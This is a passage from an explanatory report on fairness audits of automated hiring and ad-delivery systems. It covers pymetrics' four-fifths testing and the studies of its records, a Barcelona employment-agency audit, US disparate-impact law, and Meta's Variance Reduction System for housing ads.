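2. Pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players, to stand in for the likely applicants.
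3. A learning algorithm looked for patterns of play that distinguished the good employees from the comparison group. The code that the auditors saw used 64 features of the games.
4. Pymetrics tried different sets of features and tested the resulting models on a third group, usually more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and race. This test set contained equal proportions of each protected group.
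5. The company deployed the most predictive model whose impact ratios were above 0.8. If it found none, it asked the employer to reconsider which employees to learn from, or gave up.

Applicants then played the same games. Pymetrics typically did not recommend those below the 50th percentile and highly recommended those above the 70th. It checked the impact ratio at both cut-offs.

Suppose a model with all 64 features passes 50% of white players and 38% of Black players in the test set, a ratio of 0.76. Without the features from one reaction-time game, it passes 50% and 46%, a ratio of 0.92, but is slightly worse at recognising good employees. Pymetrics would deploy the second model. Neither model uses race as an input, but the company uses race to choose between them, much like the lender in an earlier section that searches for a less discriminatory model.

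### The 2021 audit

The auditors, computer scientists at Northeastern University, examined pymetrics in the summer of 2020. They asked five questions:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Do the models use sex or race as inputs?
- Could an employer get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated training data?
- Could a careless or dishonest employee of pymetrics release a biased model?
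- Does the way the company prepares its data make the test misleading?

Pymetrics gave the auditors its source code, internal documents and the working files from seven completed client projects, including the data for one of them. The auditors did not tell the company what tests they planned.

The auditors found that the code calculated the ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories, and that the models did not use demographic data. They fed the system deliberately skewed employee data but could not get a biased model to pass the test. The software did not prevent data scientists from uploading a model without testing it. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

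For the fifth question, the auditors examined how pymetrics handled skipped games. The company filled each gap with the median value for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, and groups often played differently, so the median could misrepresent them. The auditors filled the gaps in several other ways and retested the company's model. The model still met the four-fifths rule unless the employer accepted only about the top fifth of players or fewer.

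Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. To protect their independence, the auditors published the contract, took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before they delivered their findings. They gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly, but kept the final say over the text. According to the paper, the company's employees contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or change the audit's methods or results.

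The audit's scope was probably a more serious limitation than its funding. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They did not study whether the games predict job performance or check the company's yearly tests on real applicants. They therefore established that pymetrics ran its test properly, but not that a model that passed would treat real applicants equally.

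### 4.2 million applications

Bommasani and colleagues could study the models in use because pymetrics gave them its records from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto it. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The models recommended 58% of applications on average. The researchers treat the rest as rejections because the average position attracted about 2,400 applications and a recruiter was unlikely to read those pymetrics did not recommend.

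To count as showing adverse impact, a position needed an impact ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to put down to chance. The researchers tested the gap with the statistic

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups together. A value of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a model recommends 100 of 200 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants. Then p is 0.45 and z is 2.5, so the position shows adverse impact. With 20 of 40 and 7 of 20, the ratio is still 0.7, but z is only 1.1.

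Hundreds of such tests will produce dozens of significant gaps by luck. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the results of m tests by p-value. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal chances. The correction finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and treats the first k results as significant. With 772 tests, the threshold for the 82nd smallest p-value is about 0.005. On average, no more than about 5% of the results treated as significant should then be false positives.

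| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The last column uses the corrected results. Overall, pymetrics passes the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of selection rates is 0.90 (52.5% to 58.3%), above the 0.8 threshold. But 82 positions show adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded. The corresponding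 figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

Adverse impact is more common for combinations of race and sex, which the 2021 audit left out. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and Black men sent 35% to positions with adverse impact on Black men. Part of this increase may come from the method, since the highest selection rate among eight small groups tends to be higher than the highest among four large ones.

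About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers could forbid pymetrics from asking. The researchers excluded these applicants rather than guess their race, and also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They expect their figures to understate the total harm because the count omits some affected applicants and positions. That is plausible for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

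### How an average hides a position

Suppose an employer screens for two jobs, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Sales | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.86 for white applicants |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 for Black applicants |

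The combined figures pass because the sales model selects Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, which offsets most of the opposite disparity in the analyst model. Black applicants for analyst jobs are still at a disadvantage. Researchers at pymetrics had reported combined figures in an earlier study and found no ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues argue that combining the figures misapplies the federal guidance, which is meant to detect discrimination by a single employer and applies to each job separately.

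Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, but 17% of the positions showed adverse impact after the correction.

Combining jobs can also create a gap that no single job has, just as the simulated bank in an earlier section treated two groups equally in each year but not over both years. This happens if white applicants are more likely than Black applicants to choose the job whose model recommends a larger share of applicants. Measuring each job separately can therefore clear an employer as well as expose one. But it makes small employers hard to assess, because a job with 20 applicants will rarely produce a statistically significant result.

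### Why models that passed the test could fail in use

Pymetrics said that every model it deployed had impact ratios of at least 0.8 on its test set. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company had developed its models, and they did not test why their results differed from the company's. The reasons below are therefore hypotheses.

Wilson and colleagues warned that the test set might not resemble real applicants, because it contained only people who had applied to the company's past clients and had chosen to report their sex and race. Pymetrics had studied the effect of self-reporting with data from four clients and found no sign that willingness to answer differed between groups. The reliance on past clients' applicants remained an open problem, which balancing the test set does not solve. Equal numbers of Black and white players make both selection rates precise, but they do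 not make either group typical of the people who apply for a given job.

For example, suppose a model recommends 60% of people with experience in finance and 40% of everyone else, regardless of race. In a test set where the same share of each racial group has worked in finance, the impact ratio is 1. If 90% of an employer's white applicants and 30% of its Black applicants have worked in finance, the model recommends 58% of the white applicants and 46% of the Black applicants, and the ratio falls to 0.79. Only 555 models were used for the 1,746 positions, so a model that passed one test could then screen several quite different sets of applicants.

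Pymetrics tried many sets of features on the same test set, which favours models that pass by chance and could also have made the test results look too good. Even without this search, a measured ratio of 0.81 on a test set of 10,000 people split evenly among five racial groups is compatible with a true ratio of about 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. A Seldonian algorithm uses fresh data for the final test and requires a margin for error.

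The company also told the auditors that it retested models on real applicants and replaced those that failed. The 2026 results are consistent with this, since the researchers counted every application over four years, including any processed by models that pymetrics later replaced. But retesting did not prevent the disparities they found.

### Applicants rejected everywhere

When many employers use the same vendor, one person's rejections may be linked. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one bad performance could affect applications to several employers. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, which gave an applicant the same score at each, although few people applied to two such employers.

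To measure this, Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of people whom pymetrics rejected for every position they applied to with the share one would expect if the decisions were independent. For someone who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to s_k, the chance of rejection everywhere is then

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If every position rejected 42% of applicants, the average in these data, and the decisions were independent, 3% of people who applied to four positions would receive no recommendation. The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, it was 4%, but only 522 people applied to that many, and 84% of applicants applied just once. For every number of applications, the observed rate was higher than the rate expected under independence.

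The comparison does not show that sharing a vendor caused the excess, because applicants differ in ability. Suppose half the applicants are strong and have a 15% chance of rejection by each recruiter, while the other half have a 69% chance. The average is again 42%. Four independent recruiters would then reject about 11% of applicants everywhere, slightly more than pymetrics did. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

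In an earlier experiment used for comparison, economists sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large US firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to was close to what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. But the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so few differences in quality could have linked the firms' decisions. A better comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors.

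The researchers also asked pymetrics to run its models on people who had never applied for the corresponding jobs. They sampled 1,000 applicants and obtained results for 939 on 495 models. Each of the 939 got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so everyone was suitable for some jobs by the company's own standard.

Applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also simulated more realistic searches. They widened each person's choice to models that had screened someone who shared at least one model with that person, which raised the average from 1.2 to 145 models per person. When they drew applications at random from these models, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommended applicant must still be considered by a human recruiter.

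All these results come from one vendor. Screening with games may also work differently from screening résumés, including when language models screen them, which a later section covers.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Pymetrics's records end with the recommendation. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) follows candidates further, through a hiring process run by Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and an analyst turns it into search terms and filters for TalentClue, a commercial platform that returns matching profiles. The analyst then makes a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

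Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
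| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in the better jobs, but as at pymetrics, the overall figure did not show this. The agency also matched women to vacancies that paid €1,147 less on average, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appear in the data. Galdón-Clavell notes that this could reflect exclusion or how the dataset was prepared.

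It is unclear whether the software, the analysts or the employers caused these gaps. TalentClue lets an analyst filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters the analysts used, and the vendor did not disclose how it ranks profiles. The data also lack candidates' qualifications and experience, so some of the difference may have a legitimate explanation. The same person can appear in many pairings, so the significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

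The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed without any known change to the system. Men's rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher in 2017 and 1.3 points higher in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. An audit from either year would therefore have been a poor guide to the other year's results.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools but not of the rest of the hiring process, where some of Barcelona's disparities may have arisen. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and that the official example seems to merge all of it. Pymetrics would pass an audit of merged data with its overall ratio of 0.90.

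Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study in which Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 5% had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. The high pass rate is also weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

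### What makes adverse impact illegal

An impact ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself make a hiring practice illegal under US federal law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers neutral requirements with a discriminatory effect. Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

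Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out three steps for a case, much like those in the lending cases described earlier. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

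The findings about pymetrics concern only whether its models had a disparate impact. Neither research team tested whether the games predict performance, and Bommasani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a less discriminatory model was available.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its screening tools had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and neither ruling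 decided whether they do. An employer sees only its own rejections, so the vendor is much better placed to notice if rejections are linked across employers.

### The dispute over disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the disparate impact theory.

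On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will adjust their decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009, in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results.

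The office would therefore treat disparate impact only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection tests are job-related, and employers would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department says this lets businesses use aptitude tests and criminal background checks without fear of being held liable merely because results differ between groups.

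The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) replies that the law never punished statistical gaps alone, since an employer can always defend a practice that the job requires. It adds that in 1991 Congress deliberately made employers prove that the job requires the practice, after the Supreme Court had put the burden of proof on workers. In its view, only Congress and the courts can change the law, and employers who rely on the opinion do so at their own risk.

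The critics seem to have the better argument about the statute's meaning, because a merely convenient practice is not a necessity in the ordinary sense of the word. The constitutional question is harder, and the Court did not resolve it when Justice Scalia raised it in the New Haven case. But the Justice Department's opinion binds only the executive branch. It leaves Title VII unchanged and does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It also interprets Title VII, not the federal age discrimination law on which the nationwide claim against Workday rests.

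The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral action to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This creates a legal risk for a company like pymetrics, which chose among models partly by their effect on racial groups. The company could answer, as a lender could, that it judged every applicant by the same rule. It also chose the model before anyone applied, whereas New Haven threw out the results of people who had already passed. Stopping the tests is risky too, because a rejected applicant can still sue. Wilson and colleagues warned in 2021 that choosing a less accurate model to meet a fairness standard beyond the regulations could invite a lawsuit. If the four-fifths rule is removed from the regulations, choosing a less accurate model to meet that rule could carry the same risk.

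Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its guidelines. The three-step test would remain because it is in the statute, but the 0.8 threshold appears only in the guidelines.

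## Meta's learned controller for the delivery of housing ads

Pymetrics screened people who had already applied for a job. Advertising platforms can influence who applies, because people who never see an ad for a flat are unlikely to apply for it. In January 2023, as part of a legal settlement, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) began using reinforcement learning in the United States to make the audience that sees each housing ad more like the audience the advertiser targeted. An independent audit later found that the system did this, but that ads reached fewer people and cost more per person when it was used.

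### How a neutrally targeted ad gets a skewed audience

In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and other groups from seeing their ads. An ad's audience can also become skewed when the advertiser excludes nobody, because ads compete in an auction whenever someone is about to see one. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which Meta ranks the competing ads:

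total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a learned prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf.

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $10 per click and a quality score worth $0.02. Meta's model predicts that men will click 1% of the time and women 0.8%, so the ad's total value is $0.12 for men and $0.10 for women. If the best rival ad is worth $0.11 for everyone, the housing ad wins the auction only when the user is a man, although the predictions differ by only 0.2 percentage points. In practice, rival ads vary in value, so the skew is usually partial. Skew can also arise when the predictions are equal, if other advertisers bid more for women than for men.

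Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues first isolated this effect by running pairs of ads with the same neutral targeting and finding that the audiences still differed by sex and race.

### What the settlement required

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and housing advertising. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the first federal lawsuit to challenge algorithmic bias under the act. The lawsuit concerned the targeting options Meta offered advertisers, a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's chosen audience, and the delivery algorithm.

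Meta settled immediately but denied any wrongdoing, as Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) records. Guidehouse is the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance. Meta agreed to:

- stop using the tool for finding similar people in housing ads
- offer housing advertisers no targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics
- build a system to reduce differences by sex and race between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it
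- report on the results every four months

It also paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case.

### Eligible and delivery ratios

Meta called the new system the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It compares two distributions of impressions, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one person. The delivery ratio is a group's share of the ad's impressions. The eligible ratio is meant to be the share the group would have without any skew:

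eligible ratio = (recent impressions received by eligible people in the group) / (recent impressions received by all eligible people)

Eligible people are those who fit the advertiser's targeting criteria and have used Meta's services in the last 30 days. People who saw more ads in that time count for more in the eligible ratio. If an advertiser targets 500 women who each saw 60 ads and 500 men who each saw 40, the eligible ratio is 60% for women and 40% for men.

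Imana and colleagues say all ads count towards these weights, while Guidehouse says only housing ads do. If Guidehouse is right, past discrimination could affect the baseline, because a group that had received too few housing ads would have a lower eligible ratio.

The variance of an ad is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

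Variance here means the share of impressions that Meta would have to move from one group to another to match the baseline, not the usual statistical measure of spread. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5 but delivery ratios of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%.

The settlement used variance limits of 10% and 5%. For two groups of equal size, a variance of 10% means that one group gets 0.67 times as many impressions as the other, which would fail the four-fifths rule. A variance of 5% gives a ratio of 0.82, which would pass. The limits are much weaker for small groups. If Black people have an eligible ratio of 12% but receive only 2% of an ad's impressions, the variance is 10%, which is within the looser limit, even though they see the ad at 0.15 times the rate of everyone else.

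According to Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, matching the eligible ratio is a form of equal opportunity if the advertiser's targeting determines who is qualified to see the ad. If the targeting is only a rough description of the audience, matching the ratio is closer to statistical parity. They defend using the eligible ratio as the baseline partly because it does not depend on the ranking algorithm and because Meta already restricts discriminatory targeting. But if an advertiser targets a mostly white area, the VRS will steer delivery toward a mostly white audience.

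### Estimating race from surnames and ZIP codes

Meta asks its users for their sex but has no record of their race. To estimate it, Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places:

Pr(race | surname, ZIP code) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(ZIP code | race)

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a certain ZIP code. For someone with that surname in that ZIP code, the odds of being Black rather than white are 0.4 × 4 to 0.6 × 1, so the probability that the person is Black is 1.6/2.2, or about 73%. Meta assigns a person to a racial group if the probability for that group is above 50%.

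Errors in these estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half white, but only 40% of impressions go to Black people, a variance of 10%. If the method misclassifies 20% of each group as the other, the measured Black share of impressions is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. The measured Black share of the eligible audience is still 50%, so the measured variance is 6%.

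Meta also adds random noise to the counts, using a technique called differential privacy, to make it hard to infer any individual's race from the totals. It adds the noise separately to each batch of impressions, so the percentage error is largest for ads with few impressions. For example, if the noise typically changes a group's count by 10 in each batch of 100, the total is typically off by about 32 after 1,000 impressions (3.2%) and by 100 after 10,000 (1%). Meta has not disclosed the actual batch size or amount of noise.

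Guidehouse tested both choices on about 10,000 invented people whose surnames and ZIP codes came from census data.

| Method of estimating race | Average variance | Ads with variance up to 5% | Ads with variance up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold, no noise | 5.0% | 54.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% threshold, with noise | 6.7% | 32.9% | 85.3% |
| 60% threshold, no noise | 9.3% | 12.9% | 59.5% |

Noise tends to increase the measured variance because it creates apparent differences where there are none, so it usually makes Meta's results look slightly worse. The choice of threshold mattered more. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable because it is common practice, but at 60% the same invented ads would have looked much less fair.

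### How the controller works

The VRS changes an ad's chance of winning by multiplying the part of its total value that depends on the bid. In the example above, this part is $0.08 for women, and the ad needs a multiplier above 1.125 to beat the rival. A learned controller decides when to raise the bid. Timmaraju and colleagues describe it as a Markov decision process, the framework that the simulated lender used, with the following parts:

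- State: a vector of numbers that summarises the person's behaviour on Meta's services, and whether each group has so far received too many or too few of the ad's impressions. Meta excludes race, sex and features derived from them when it computes the vector.
- Actions: raise the bid or leave it alone. In a second version, the controller lowers the bid instead of leaving it alone.
- Reward: after each batch of impressions, the number that went to under-served groups minus the number that went to over-served groups.

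For example, if women have received too few impressions and the next ten go to seven women and three men, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4. The controller isn't given data on which seven people were women, and the privacy noise makes even the total inexact.

It must therefore work out each person's contribution from the totals. During training, a neural network gives each person in a batch a number based on their vector, and the training algorithm adjusts the network until the numbers add up to roughly the batch's reward. Over many batches, the network learns to give positive numbers to people with vectors like those of women when women are under-served. The controller then raises the bid for anyone with a positive number.

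In effect, the controller learns to infer people's sex and race from their behaviour. Withholding this information protects privacy better than storing everyone's race, but the controller needs some indication of who belongs to each group to correct a disparity. According to Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023), the noise is partly meant to stop the system from learning individuals' characteristics with much accuracy.

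Meta trains the controller in a simulator that replays real auctions. Training starts by randomly raising bids or leaving them unchanged, and the algorithm learns only from batches in which every bid was raised. The algorithm also adds a mirror image of each batch, in which under-served groups become over-served and the reward changes sign, so that the controller learns to correct disparities in either direction. The policy does not change while it is in use.

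The controller's task is simpler than most reinforcement learning because its decisions do not affect which person comes next. It can therefore choose the action with the higher immediate reward, as in a bandit problem. It receives only the direction of a disparity, so it responds to a gap of one percentage point as strongly as to a gap of 20.

Meta trains separate controllers for sex and race, and the system raises the bid only if both vote to raise it. Timmaraju and colleagues tried giving more weight to the characteristic with the larger disparity, but equal weights worked better.

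Meta fixed the upward multiplier at a value meant to bring a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the downward one at a value meant to bring the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. The version that can lower bids therefore seems better at withholding an ad than at delivering it. If women and Black people are both under-served, this version, as Timmaraju and colleagues describe it, raises the bid only for people whom both controllers favour, mostly Black women, and lowers it for everyone else. The reward does not discourage this, because it does not include the advertiser's costs or the number of different people who see the ad.

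### Meta's own tests

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in the simulator and then for two weeks on Meta's services, where they compared each with ordinary delivery. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%.

| Version | Sex, simulated | Sex, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can only raise bids | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
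| Can raise and lower bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These are relative reductions, so if 40% of ads had exceeded the limit by race under ordinary delivery, a 54% reduction would leave about 18% above it. The live results were weaker than the simulated ones, partly because the simulator does not fully reproduce real auctions.

Meta acknowledges that the system has less opportunity to correct the delivery of ads with few impressions, and that there are delays between measuring a disparity and acting on it. It also says that a system with several goals is unlikely to achieve all of them perfectly.

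### Compliance targets and the outside reviewer

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced the compliance targets in January 2023. They set the share of housing ads that must have a variance within each limit, and became stricter during 2023. The table covers ads with at least 300 impressions. The latest results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

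| Characteristic and limit | First target | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. But even in 2024, more than a third of ads had a variance above 5% by race.

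Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse received the number of impressions per group for each ad, with the ads' identities disguised, and recalculated the variances. Its results matched Meta's exactly. It also used invented data to check how Meta samples eligible people, estimates their race and adds up their impressions.

These checks can find mistakes in the calculations, but they cannot show whether Meta's counts were correct. Guidehouse had no records of individual impressions, did not run test ads and received no information about costs. Guidehouse found that Meta omits some impressions, for example when it doesn't know someone's sex or can't estimate their race, but concluded that these omissions were too rare to affect compliance.

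### An audit with paired ads

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once as an ordinary ad and once declared as a housing ad, and inferred that the declaration would turn the system on. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair ad to go mainly to Black women and the golf ad mainly to white men.

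For each ad, the auditors uploaded a list of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who see an ad, but not their race. The auditors chose Black voters from some regions and white voters from others so that they could infer race from region.

Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The two versions had separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. With six ads, two characteristics and three repetitions, there were 36 pairs.

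Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the VRS, so there was less to correct.

The auditors could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that used the VRS. This is somewhat circular, because any system that delivered ads consistently would appear to have low variance. But the estimates (42% Black and 45% male) were close to the makeup of the accounts Meta had matched to the uploaded lists (43% and 45%). This agreement is fairly good independent evidence that the system worked as intended.

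The ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the VRS, and the cost per person reached was 12.0% higher. For the hair ad, the auditors also reported the change for each group.

| Comparison | Change in people reached | Change in people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Race, audience 1 | Black: −113 | White: +165 |
| Race, audience 2 | Black: −268 | White: −36 |
| Race, audience 3 | Black: −221 | White: +41 |
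| Sex, audience 1 | Women: −78 | Men: −13 |
| Sex, audience 2 | Women: −202 | Men: −126 |
| Sex, audience 3 | Women: −121 | Men: −2 |

Both groups lost people in four of the six comparisons, and only one comparison showed the under-served group gaining more people than the other group lost. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because the changes for men were miscalculated in the original.

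By October 2023, Meta had voluntarily begun using the VRS for job and credit ads in the United States, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). When the auditors declared the hair ad as housing, 43–44% of impressions went to Black people. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55–60%, not much below the 60–65% for an ordinary ad. The settlement set no targets for jobs and credit, so Meta may have used looser limits. The test involved only one ad, but it suggests that a voluntary version of a fairness system may not work as well as the mandatory one.

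The audit is probably more reliable about the direction of the effect on cost than about its size. The two versions of an ad had separate audiences, so they may have faced different competition. The comparison also attributes to the VRS everything that changes when an advertiser declares that an ad is for housing. The system took a few hours to start working, so a 24-hour campaign may not represent longer ones. Large housing campaigns could also behave differently from $20 ads for hair products.

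### Objections to the metric

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could satisfy the settlement without giving more people a chance to see housing ads. They first object that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, both sexes receive 100 impressions, so with an even baseline the variance is zero. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

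The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it receives. They allow up to 19% of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed the 10% limit for race, and these could be the largest ads. The auditors estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political ads with a total of about 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% of these ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, whereas a random 19% would account for only about 19%.

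There is no evidence that Meta exempted its largest advertisers. In 2024, ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits slightly more often than all ads with at least 300. But 1,000 impressions is still a small campaign, and the published results group ads just above that size with ads that had a million. The auditors recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes.

The settlement also permits levelling down. Suppose an ad would normally reach 600 men and 400 women, who each see it once, and the eligible audience is evenly divided. Meta could eliminate the 10% variance by reaching either 500 of each or 400 of each. In the second case, 200 fewer men see the ad and no more women do. Requiring that the total number of people reached not fall would rule this out. It would still allow women to replace some of the men who would have seen the ad, which may be unavoidable when the budget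 is fixed.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the VRS doesn't cover disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics. As in the earlier lending example, an ad could therefore pass separate checks for sex and race but still fail to reach most Black women.

In Meta's defence, the settlement defined success by impressions, and Meta met the targets that the Justice Department had accepted. The first two objections therefore apply mainly to the agreement. The objection about lost reach also applies to Meta's design, because the agreement did not require that loss.

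### Splitting the budget

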